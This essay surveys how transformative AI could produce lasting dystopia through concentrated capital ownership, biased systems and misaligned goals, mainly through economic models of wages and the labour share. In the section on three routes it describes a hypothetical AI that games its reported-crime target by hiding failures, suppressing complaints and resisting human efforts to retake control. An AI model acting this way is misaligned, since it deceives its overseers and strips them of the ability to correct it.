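# How Transformative AI Could Lead to Dystopia: Unequal Access, Biased Systems and Mismatched Goals

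## What counts as a dystopia after transformative AI, and what could lead to one?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns human extinction. Other work considers futures in which people survive but live badly, because a few owners hold nearly everything or nobody can correct the systems that govern them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have described three main routes to such a future: unequal ownership of and access to AI, biased systems that determine people's chances in life, and AI that pursues goals its makers or society did not intend.

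### What makes AI transformative

Holden Karnofsky drew the comparison with past revolutions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while setting priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. The comparison leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which would make AI transformative. First, AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. Second, it could perform, at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages. Third, a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition. The third alternative matters a good deal for dystopia, because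 a state could acquire near-total surveillance while most people still had jobs.

Economists tend to define transformative AI more strictly, because they need a definition they can put into a model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it as AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at least three to five times the historical average. AI could meet the second definition and still leave people plenty of paid work. Predictions that wages will stop mattering generally rest on the first.

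Much of the economic literature also takes the technology as given. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount asking the economists at a 2025 conference to suspend disbelief, assume AI like a "country of geniuses in a data center", and work out the consequences for their own fields. The resulting papers are about what follows if such AI exists and are not evidence that it will.

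The transformation has not happened as of late 2026, but AI systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an evaluation organisation, that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform was doubling about every seven months. They also cite researchers who already count current models as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. But they call the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, mostly because adoption has been slow and firms have yet to reorganise.

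### Dystopia without extinction

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or the world could keep "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

Ord then sorts these dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the situation, but people cannot coordinate to change it. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Because refusing to help with the killing is also punished by death, each person does best to obey as long as the others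 do. The system therefore lasts even though it has no tyrant and nobody supports it.

In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a real example on the scale of one country. In a desired dystopia, most people mistakenly want the world they have. The EA Forum entry takes its example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined people handing over more and more of life to AI agents or digital copies of minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The result would be a technologically advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

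Bostrom's example, a world without conscious beings, looks closer to extinction than to the oppression in Orwell's. The term can also cover much better futures. Ord measures a future against the best that humanity could have had, and by that standard, as the EA Forum entry points out, a classical utilitarian might find a dystopia in a world where everyone forever lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Economists use the word more loosely, in a way that could cover a single bad decade. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the agenda of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quotes their warning that without thoughtful management "the outcome could be dystopian", with more inequality, mass unemployment and social instability.

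A more useful definition lies between these extremes. A dystopia is a lasting state of society in which humanity survives but most people are deprived, dominated or without a say.

### Why inequality alone is not enough

Inequality is not part of that definition, and some arithmetic shows why. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, give US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stock.

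In a hypothetical economy of a hundred people, AI has increased total income fiftyfold. One owner takes 90 per cent of it and the other 99 people split the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.89, about twice the American figure for income, yet each of the 99 has roughly five times the old average income. With the same split but no growth, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.89, but each of the 99 would be living on a tenth of the old average. The coefficient measures only relative shares, so it doesn't show whether people are comfortable or destitute, or who makes the laws.

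Three further tests help determine whether a future counts as a dystopia. The first is whether most people are deprived, in absolute terms, of material needs such as food, housing and medical care. The second is whether they lose their ability to influence the decisions that govern them. People have that influence through votes and courts, and because employers and governments need their work and taxes. The third is whether the situation can be reversed.

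A society counts as a dystopia if most of its people are deprived or have lost their say, and if they also have no realistic means of getting out. The second condition requires practical irreversibility, not just stability. *What is lock in*, an essay from the group Formation Research, defines lock-in as a situation in which a feature of the world, good or bad, stays stable for a long time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use a stricter standard, by which a change is practically irreversible when no motivated group, with the will, knowledge and resources it has, could undo it. A constitution that citizens keep for centuries because they like it is stable, but they could amend it next year. A famine, or a junta that falls after three years, is a disaster but not a dystopia.

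If the 99 in the rich economy have free elections, independent courts and a press that the owner does not control, their society is grossly unequal but not a dystopia. They have plenty, and they have enough say to vote to tax the owner. But their society may not be safe. Somebody might one day withhold the income they live on, and a person with nine tenths of all income can afford to buy newspapers, fund candidates and hire guards, so the answers to the tests could change within a few years.

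In a second society, all hundred people receive the same comfortable income, so the Gini coefficient is 0. An AI system makes every public decision, and nobody can vote it out, amend its rules or switch it off. This society is still a dystopia, because its members have lost their say and cannot get it back. If the system makes a mistake, or their children want something different, they can only ask for a change. Some readers will disagree with calling this a dystopia, particularly if the members are content.

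### From *Manna* to the research literature

Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna* imagines two societies with the same technology. In the United States, software that first directs fast-food workers through headsets spreads until most people have no jobs, and the state puts them in cheap housing projects with little hope of leaving. In Australia, a community built on shared ownership gives everyone the goods that automation produces. The narrator gets in because his father once bought stock in the project. Karl Widerquist's *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”* (Basic Income News, 2014) describes the American housing as humane but highly restricted. The unemployed Americans do not starve, but they have no say in how they live, and ownership is the difference between them and the Australians.

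The physicist Max Tegmark widened the range in his book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve scenarios for the world after very advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes them for the Future of Life Institute. Humanity disappears in three of them. In the others, people live under very different arrangements, including a surveillance state that Tegmark named "1984" and a world where an AI keeps some humans much as a zoo keeps animals. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI runs society by strict rules and most people think this is a good thing. This is nearly the equal but powerless society, and it is a more natural example of a desired dystopia than Bostrom's because people still exist in it.

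*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviews the research literature, whereas Brain and Tegmark explored possibilities. It groups the possible effects of AI under science, cooperation, power, knowledge and values, with unequal access and discrimination under power and mismatched goals under values. The survey leaves open whether AI will make society more or less equal. Faster growth may well lift many people out of poverty, but Clarke and Whittlestone had particular difficulty finding research on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way.

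### Three routes

Unequal ownership and access is the route to dystopia with the most economic theory behind it. Capital is everything productive besides human labour, including chips, data centres and robots. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for their work; if a country earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent and its capital share is 40. Growiec and colleagues stress that the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, because everyone has exactly one brain, while capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. If machines take over the work, income shifts from labour to capital, which few people own. Access could also become unequal if a company or state kept the most capable models for itself. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a feedback loop in which firms with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win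 more customers and can then acquire still more of all three. In their extreme case, a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else for a long time.

Biased systems threaten people's chances more directly. Algorithmic bias means systematic and unfair differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, for instance when it screens job applicants or guides the police. Clarke and Whittlestone observe that AI already has discriminatory effects on marginalised groups, and that the same groups are less likely to benefit from advances such as personalised health care. It is doubtful that this could produce a dystopia by itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias out of their framework because humanity has made much progress against it over the past century, which they take as a sign that it is reversible to a significant degree. The progress is real, but it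 came about because people could see the discrimination, challenge it in court or apply to a different employer. If many institutions use the same few systems to make decisions, applying elsewhere no longer helps, and discrimination may become harder to see and to challenge in court.

Alignment research addresses mismatched goals by trying to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers, users or society want. The difficulty starts in training, when developers repeatedly adjust a system's parameters until it scores well on some measure, usually a proxy for what people care about. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of an AI system that runs law enforcement and has learned to minimise reported crime. At first reported crime falls and law enforcement seems to be improving, so the state trains fewer human officers. As the system grows more capable, it finds other ways to lower the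 number, such as hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Reported crime keeps falling, but the figures become less and less accurate. When people try to take back control, the system may resist, because their success would raise reported crime again.

In a later essay, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI above power imbalances between countries, though he thinks those are very important too. He is unsure whether AI that defeated humanity would kill people or only stop them from interfering, so the result could be extinction or dystopia. People could also lose influence slowly, without a dramatic defeat, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Clarke and Whittlestone think competition pushes in that direction, because those who refuse to automate decisions fall behind those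 who automate them. Everyone might dislike the direction and still have good reason to continue, much as in Alexander's society of electric shocks.

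## Would full automation send nearly all income to the owners of capital?

Concentrated ownership of capital makes incomes very unequal only if capital earns a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of two private firms that produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots. Their dominance adds very little to inequality because carrots bring in so little money. According to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, capital has traditionally earned about a third of total income and labour about two thirds. People who predict that AI will push capital's share close to 100 per cent assume that machines will be able to replace people in nearly all work and will then keep multiplying.

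### How easily machines replace people

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a per cent more, it is 0.5. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. Hammers and workers, for example, are complements because a workshop with plenty of hammers gains little from another one unless it also hires somebody to use it.

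The usual way to build this number into a model is the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = A × [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, then capital income divided by labour income equals a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r. Accumulating capital therefore raises capital's share of income when σ is above 1, because r is then positive, and lowers it when σ is below 1, because r is then negative.

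The difference is large. In the table, capital starts with a third of income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share afterwards | Change in output | Change in wages | Change in the return on each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | +43% | +104% | −98% |
| 1 | 33% | +115% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | 61% | +196% | +72% | −46% |
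| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | +300% | none | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners end up with ten times as many machines but only about a fifth of their old income, because machines are so plentiful that each one earns almost nothing. Computers have so far followed a somewhat similar pattern. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that they do a huge amount of work but account for only a tiny share of household spending, because computation has become so cheap.

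If capital per worker grows tenfold and the elasticity is 2, the capital share rises to 61 per cent, but wages still rise by 72 per cent. If capital per worker grew a hundredfold, the capital share would reach 83 per cent and wages would quadruple. Workers can therefore get richer while labour's share of income falls, as long as people and machines still complement each other to some extent.

When machines are perfect substitutes for people, extra machines no longer make workers more productive. The formula simply adds labour and machines together, counting each worker as a fixed quantity of machine. No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. In the example, output quadruples but wages don't change, and with a hundred times the original capital, the owners would receive 98 per cent of income.

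### Piketty's theory, past and future

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless it is interrupted, for example by a war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and get into more investments, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. But this widens income gaps indefinitely only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, and Piketty believed it had been for centuries.

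In their December 2025 essay, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argue that Piketty was wrong about that. The capital share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, which would be a strange coincidence if capital accumulation kept raising it. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If capital could have driven growth by itself, better technology should have kept speeding growth up, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

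Piketty's main evidence for an elasticity above 1 comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share was also low, whereas an elasticity below 1 implies that it should have been high. Trammell and Patel suggest other explanations for the low share, including the unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

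This is a strong case against Piketty on the past, but it offers little reassurance about the future, because all those estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel compare those economies to a desert where a few people own every well. If each owner digs more wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls. Robots that can build, run and repair other robots would stay useful as they multiplied, so their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn very high wages.

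The current distribution of capital gives an idea of who would receive this income. Trammell and Patel estimated the Gini coefficient of over 0.9 for American public stock from the holdings of four groups: the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of household-owned public stock, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.90. The figure of 0.75 for wealth is a little less certain. The essay at first gave 0.83, from a UBS report that is no longer online and that Trammell suspects was wrong.

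If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a bigger rise, because the poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses would be of little use in an automated economy. They suggest a coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality after that would depend a good deal on inheritance and capital taxes. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so without redistribution they would depend entirely on whatever wages remained.

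### What would happen to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do tasks up to a limit of complexity that rises over time. Firms can use either people or machines for tasks below the limit, but only people for those above it. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can produce.

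At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the automated tasks cheaply, and people concentrate on the others, where their labor is scarce and valuable. But each newly automated task also pushes people into a shrinking set of jobs. Eventually too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and some go back to work that machines can also do, where they earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead. From then on, all workers earn that wage.

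This can happen well before machines can do everything. With ten units of capital per worker, people lose their advantage once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, which uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of just 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. The low elasticity makes workers very valuable while they are still a bottleneck, so their wages have further to fall.

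Capital accumulation has the opposite effect, because adding machines makes workers scarce again as long as some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario in Korinek and Suh | What happens to tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share that needs people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | They rise roughly with output, which grows about 2% a year |
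| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large part, but a long tail of human tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two thirds, and then stays flat while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. The size of the drop follows from the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose.

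Wages could also rise for ever while the labour share goes to zero. With the same parameters and an endless supply of human tasks, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks that needs people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent a year, however, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share of income tends to zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition gives the limit as one in this case, but that doesn't fit the growth rates they derive.)

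Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but reaches the same conclusion about the labour share. Restrepo assumes that AI can learn to do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The model separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and perhaps hospitality. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, so machines eventually take part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

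Under full automation, an employer would pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Getting there could take a lot of computing power. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of between 10^16 and 10^18 for a human brain. By these figures, the world's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, and labour could still earn up to half of all income at that point. If AI needed fewer operations, that point would come sooner.

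The optimistic part of Restrepo's model is that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output. But a competitive market has already arranged production so that no such move can raise it. So workers as a group must earn at least as much as before, although some can lose.

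This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models start from different conditions. Restrepo's economy begins with no computing power, so the workers in the zone need nothing that anyone else wants. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with 4.6 units of capital each, and they earn well because labor is scarce relative to capital. Once machines can do everything, the rental price of capital roughly triples. Workers in a zone without AI would have to rent their capital at the new price, so they would earn no more inside the zone than outside.

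Korinek and Suh's assumption seems more realistic, since almost everybody works with equipment, land or energy that somebody else could use. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails if other resources are scarce, but he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though this is good news mainly for landowners. The possibility that AI could also speed up research is a better reason for optimism. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, automated research raises the returns to both capital and labour, so wages could rise again after the collapse.

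The transition could also be easier or harder on workers than the final state. If computing power is the limiting factor in Restrepo's model, firms automate gradually and wages change without sudden jumps. If algorithms are the limiting factor, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and some workers can suddenly lose much of their income while others briefly earn a premium.

### Why the capital share might stop short of 100 per cent

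Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make machines easier to substitute for people and that capital's share of income will rise, but disagrees with Trammell and Patel about how far. Albrecht distinguishes three scenarios: a historical one, where the capital share stays at 30 or 40 per cent; a transition, where it might reach 50, 60 or 70 per cent and then settle; and an endpoint, where labour gets nothing. In Albrecht's view, Trammell and Patel jump from the historical scenario straight to the endpoint.

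According to Albrecht, labour's share of income can fall to zero in two ways. One is for capital and labour to be perfect substitutes, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. The other is for capital to grow without limit, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 and a return on capital that stays high enough for people to keep investing, however much capital accumulates.

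The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 shows how accumulation can stop. Suppose a machine at first earns its owner 12 per cent of its price each year, while savers want a 3 per cent return for waiting and machines lose 5 per cent of their value annually. Nobody adds to the capital stock once the return has dropped to 8 per cent, which happens when capital per worker has quadrupled. The capital share then settles at 50 per cent and wages are a third higher than at the start, which is Albrecht's transition scenario. The return in this example never falls below 4 per cent, a third of its starting level, so capital would grow without limit only if the return savers want and the rate of depreciation added up to less than that.

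AI might make that hurdle much higher. A graphics chip that still works well can lose most of its value because next year's chip is much better. Albrecht thinks the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose a total of 30 per cent of its value each year. With another 3 per cent to compensate investors for waiting, the return on capital would have to stay above 33 per cent for ever. Scarce land, energy or materials would make such a return even harder to sustain.

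Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also argue that all national income need not go to the owners of capital, even as automation approaches completeness. They call that outcome capital dominance and derive a condition that determines whether it happens.

Albrecht is right that a rising share does not have to reach 100 per cent, and the middle scenario deserves more attention than Trammell and Patel give it. The argument about obsolescence is less decisive. A chip loses value because a better one becomes available for the same money, so each year's savings also buy more computing power. Albrecht acknowledges that fast progress both raises the hurdle and keeps returns high, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. Trammell and Patel cite a depreciation rate of 30 per cent for graphics chips, but they expect interest rates under full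 automation to be many times higher than 5 per cent. Korinek and Suh assume a gross return of 50 per cent and a hurdle of 14 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a robot economy would earn on its own investment, which no one has yet been able to observe.

The claim that perfect substitution is an unlikely special case is also weaker than it looks. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, yet capital and labour become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task. Anyone who accepts that machines will be able to do every task at a reasonable cost has therefore already accepted something close to perfect substitution. Workers in these models still earn what the equivalent machine would cost, contrary to Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless.

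Workers may not gain much even if capital's share of income stops short of 100 per cent. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model and give it a tenth of income. Capital accumulation then eventually stops, as Albrecht expects, and labour keeps a positive share. But with the model's other parameters and one unit of minerals per worker, accumulation stops only when there is more than 100,000 times as much capital as labour, and labour then gets less than a thousandth of one per cent of income. Wages also end up lower than without the scarce minerals, and they collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need people.

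Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has made a related criticism, and Albrecht reports that the two reach much the same conclusion. Krier argues that people keep a comparative advantage as long as a person working with AI does even slightly better than AI alone. Krier thinks this could hold for roughly 10 to 20 years, because AI progresses unevenly, robots lag behind software, and firms need years to reorganise. The argument is therefore more about a substantial middle period than about the endpoint. Having a comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. Restrepo compares AI to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country can produce every kind of essential work itself, and its costs set the price of the small country's labour.

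Krier also expects lasting demand for things that people want from other people, and this may be the best reason to think that labour could keep a large share even after machines can do everything. Nobody who goes to a concert to see a human pianist will accept a robot, however well it plays. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), written by Trammell as a follow-up, takes this possibility seriously and gives an example. Suppose a person gets up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 unit from human services, and each extra purchase of either kind adds less than the one before:

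satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, with 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 unit of human services, about half of all spending goes to human services. If machine-made goods double to 10 units and human services stay at 1, that share rises to about 99 per cent. People then have so many machine-made goods that they hardly value another one, so even a mild taste for human company could push the labour share towards 100 per cent.

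Trammell still thinks that such tastes will probably only slow the fall in the labour share. Other things will stay scarce too, such as minerals and natural beaches. In the United States, mining already accounts for 1.2 per cent of GDP, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent. Time is also limited, so a person who would enjoy a human concert may skip it for something more exciting made by a machine. And inventors keep creating new goods. Coca-Cola Original's share of the American soda market has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, because other companies developed hundreds of alternatives instead of making ever more of one rival drink.

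These are analogies, and Trammell admits that the arguments vary in rigour. Coca-Cola's customers were not choosing between humans and machines, so the decline of its market share may be a poor guide to how people will value each other. But the labour share could stay above zero without changing much for most people. It might settle below 5 per cent, or consist mainly of the earnings of a few star performers.

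Growiec and colleagues treat physical machines and thinking as complements, with people and AI both supplying the thinking. If AI remains a tool that people need to direct, labour keeps a stable share of income. If AI can do all the thinking by itself, thinking becomes abundant, and income goes increasingly to the owners of computers and robots, which are scarcer.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

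In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) called the data mixed, although payroll records already showed early-career employment falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2026, a paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen with a title beginning *No Widespread Displacement* nevertheless estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

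The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that there was no clear fall in total employment. A Statistics Canada study, covered by the news site Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

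The largest American figure is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs below the pre-pandemic trend, from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in November 2026. The shortfall comes mostly from firms not hiring people rather than laying them off, and the report lists AI only as a possible cause.

There is less direct evidence on the labour share. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, which found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. Trammell and Patel note that the American capital share has risen to as much as 44 per cent in the business sector outside farming, though it is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole. Much of this shift happened before generative AI. Forethought cites research by Joachim Hubmer, who attributes the fall in the American labour share in recent decades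 to technology that made capital more useful.

This evidence cannot yet show where the labour share will end up. The studies of young workers count jobs, but employment can fall without the labour share falling, because a firm that hires fewer juniors may pay its senior staff more. Early wage trends may also be a poor guide to the long run. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise for a while before they collapse, while in their scenario with a bout of automation, wages collapse early and then recover.

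It would be more informative to know whether people who lose work to AI find new tasks where human labour is still scarce, because the recovery in Korinek and Suh's model depends on such tasks. The return on chips and data centres, after subtracting losses from obsolescence, would also be more informative. If it stayed high while their number grew many times over, Albrecht's stopping point would look much further away.

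## Would the gap become permanent, and could redistribution close it?

People with little capital can cope with a falling labour share for a while if they can still save and buy capital. The worry about a "permanent underclass" is that they will soon lose that chance. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes an essay by Jasmine Sun, which says that many people in the AI industry think workers have only a limited time left to build wealth. In their view, once machines can do all the work, everyone will stay in the class they have reached, and people without capital will live on welfare. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect this.

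An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which Scott Alexander summarises in his reply *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, explains how the gap could become permanent. In this scenario, AI replaces entrepreneurs as well as employees, so nobody can rise by founding a company. AI advisers also make everyone an equally good investor. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, and a family that starts a thousand times richer than its neighbours stays that way. Trammell and Patel instead expect the gap to keep growing, because the rich would save more and earn higher returns.

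### How positions could freeze

Most people first acquire capital through their wages. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, describe a class of Americans who are in the top tenth of the population for wages, income from capital and total income. They make up about 3 per cent of Americans, and their share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico, where the rich mostly don't work for a salary, the figure is below 1 per cent. The essay's Italian translation, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, puts this class's average income from capital at $20,548 a person, while 60 per cent of American households have almost none. A family with both kinds of income is hard to ruin, because it can rely on its salaries in a bad year for the stock market and on its investments if someone loses a job.

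Milanović and Gilman think this arrangement is coming to an end. In an earlier piece, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović described four groups that might replace it. The bottom group has skills nobody needs, lives on lifelong benefits and watches cheap streamed entertainment. Service workers are above them, earning low to moderate wages in jobs they could lose to AI at any time. The third group has both high salaries and capital, and the top group consists of perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich owners. Some people could still move between groups. Well-paid employees may in time buy into the most profitable companies, and AI may ruin some capitalists by making their capital obsolete.

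Without wages, the growth of a fortune depends on its return and on how much of that return the owner saves. Suppose two families both earn 20 per cent a year, but one saves 80 per cent of its income and the other saves half. Their fortunes then grow by 16 and 10 per cent a year, and the ratio of the first to the second rises about fivefold in 30 years. If the thriftier family also earns 25 per cent, the ratio rises nearly fourteenfold. In an economy that still needed workers, this much saving would eventually push returns down and wages up, but full automation would remove that check.

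The rich can earn higher returns partly because some investments are closed to everyone else. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in things like unpublished technology, which only large investors can afford to investigate. Extreme inequality could strengthen the trend, because firms gain little from selling shares to the public if the public has hardly any money. AI could also weaken it by making private firms easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money.

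Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 offers a partial test. It was the first stock market listing by a company whose main business is developing the most advanced AI models, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), and it valued the company at $1.5 trillion. More than half of the institutional investors who applied got no shares, yet every customer of the broker Robinhood who wanted shares got at least one. Small investors received about 15 per cent of the shares on offer, according to 第一财经 in *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That share of an $81 billion offering is about $12 billion, or less than 1 per cent of the company, and small investors could buy directly only after the company's value had reached $1.5 trillion. International Business Times' *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Could Make Early Investors Billions* (2026) describes the early investors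 who gained most from the growth before that. The public can share in such growth indirectly when listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

Inheritance would matter more too. Young people now save from their wages, but in an automated economy their wealth would depend on how much their parents own, how much the parents pass on and how many children share it. Heirs have often spent family fortunes, and an heir who did so in an automated economy could never earn the money back. Trammell and Patel expect more families to prevent this with trusts, which can already pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital. They suggest AI could make such commitments easier to enforce.

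The same logic applies to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because imported equipment and methods make their workers much more productive. If nobody needs the workers, this catching up stops. Oil and minerals would help only some countries, since natural resources earn roughly 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in the developing world.

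### Reasons to doubt the freeze

Alexander gives eight reasons why people's economic positions might not become permanent, some of them openly science fiction, such as colonies around other stars. A more familiar reason is that large families divide their wealth. A fortune split among four children in each generation soon becomes ordinary, and artificial wombs and robot nannies could allow a rich person to have thousands of children. Alexander doubts this would matter much, because other rich people would keep their fortunes intact.

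People could also invest part of a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In Alexander's example, the payment is $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saves half has $25 million by the start of the second year. That is very rich by today's standards, but a billionaire's $1 billion would have grown to $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much as the saver has. If everyone earns the same return, the ratios between their investments don't change, so saving mostly creates new inequalities among the less wealthy, for instance between people who have been saving for centuries and those born later.

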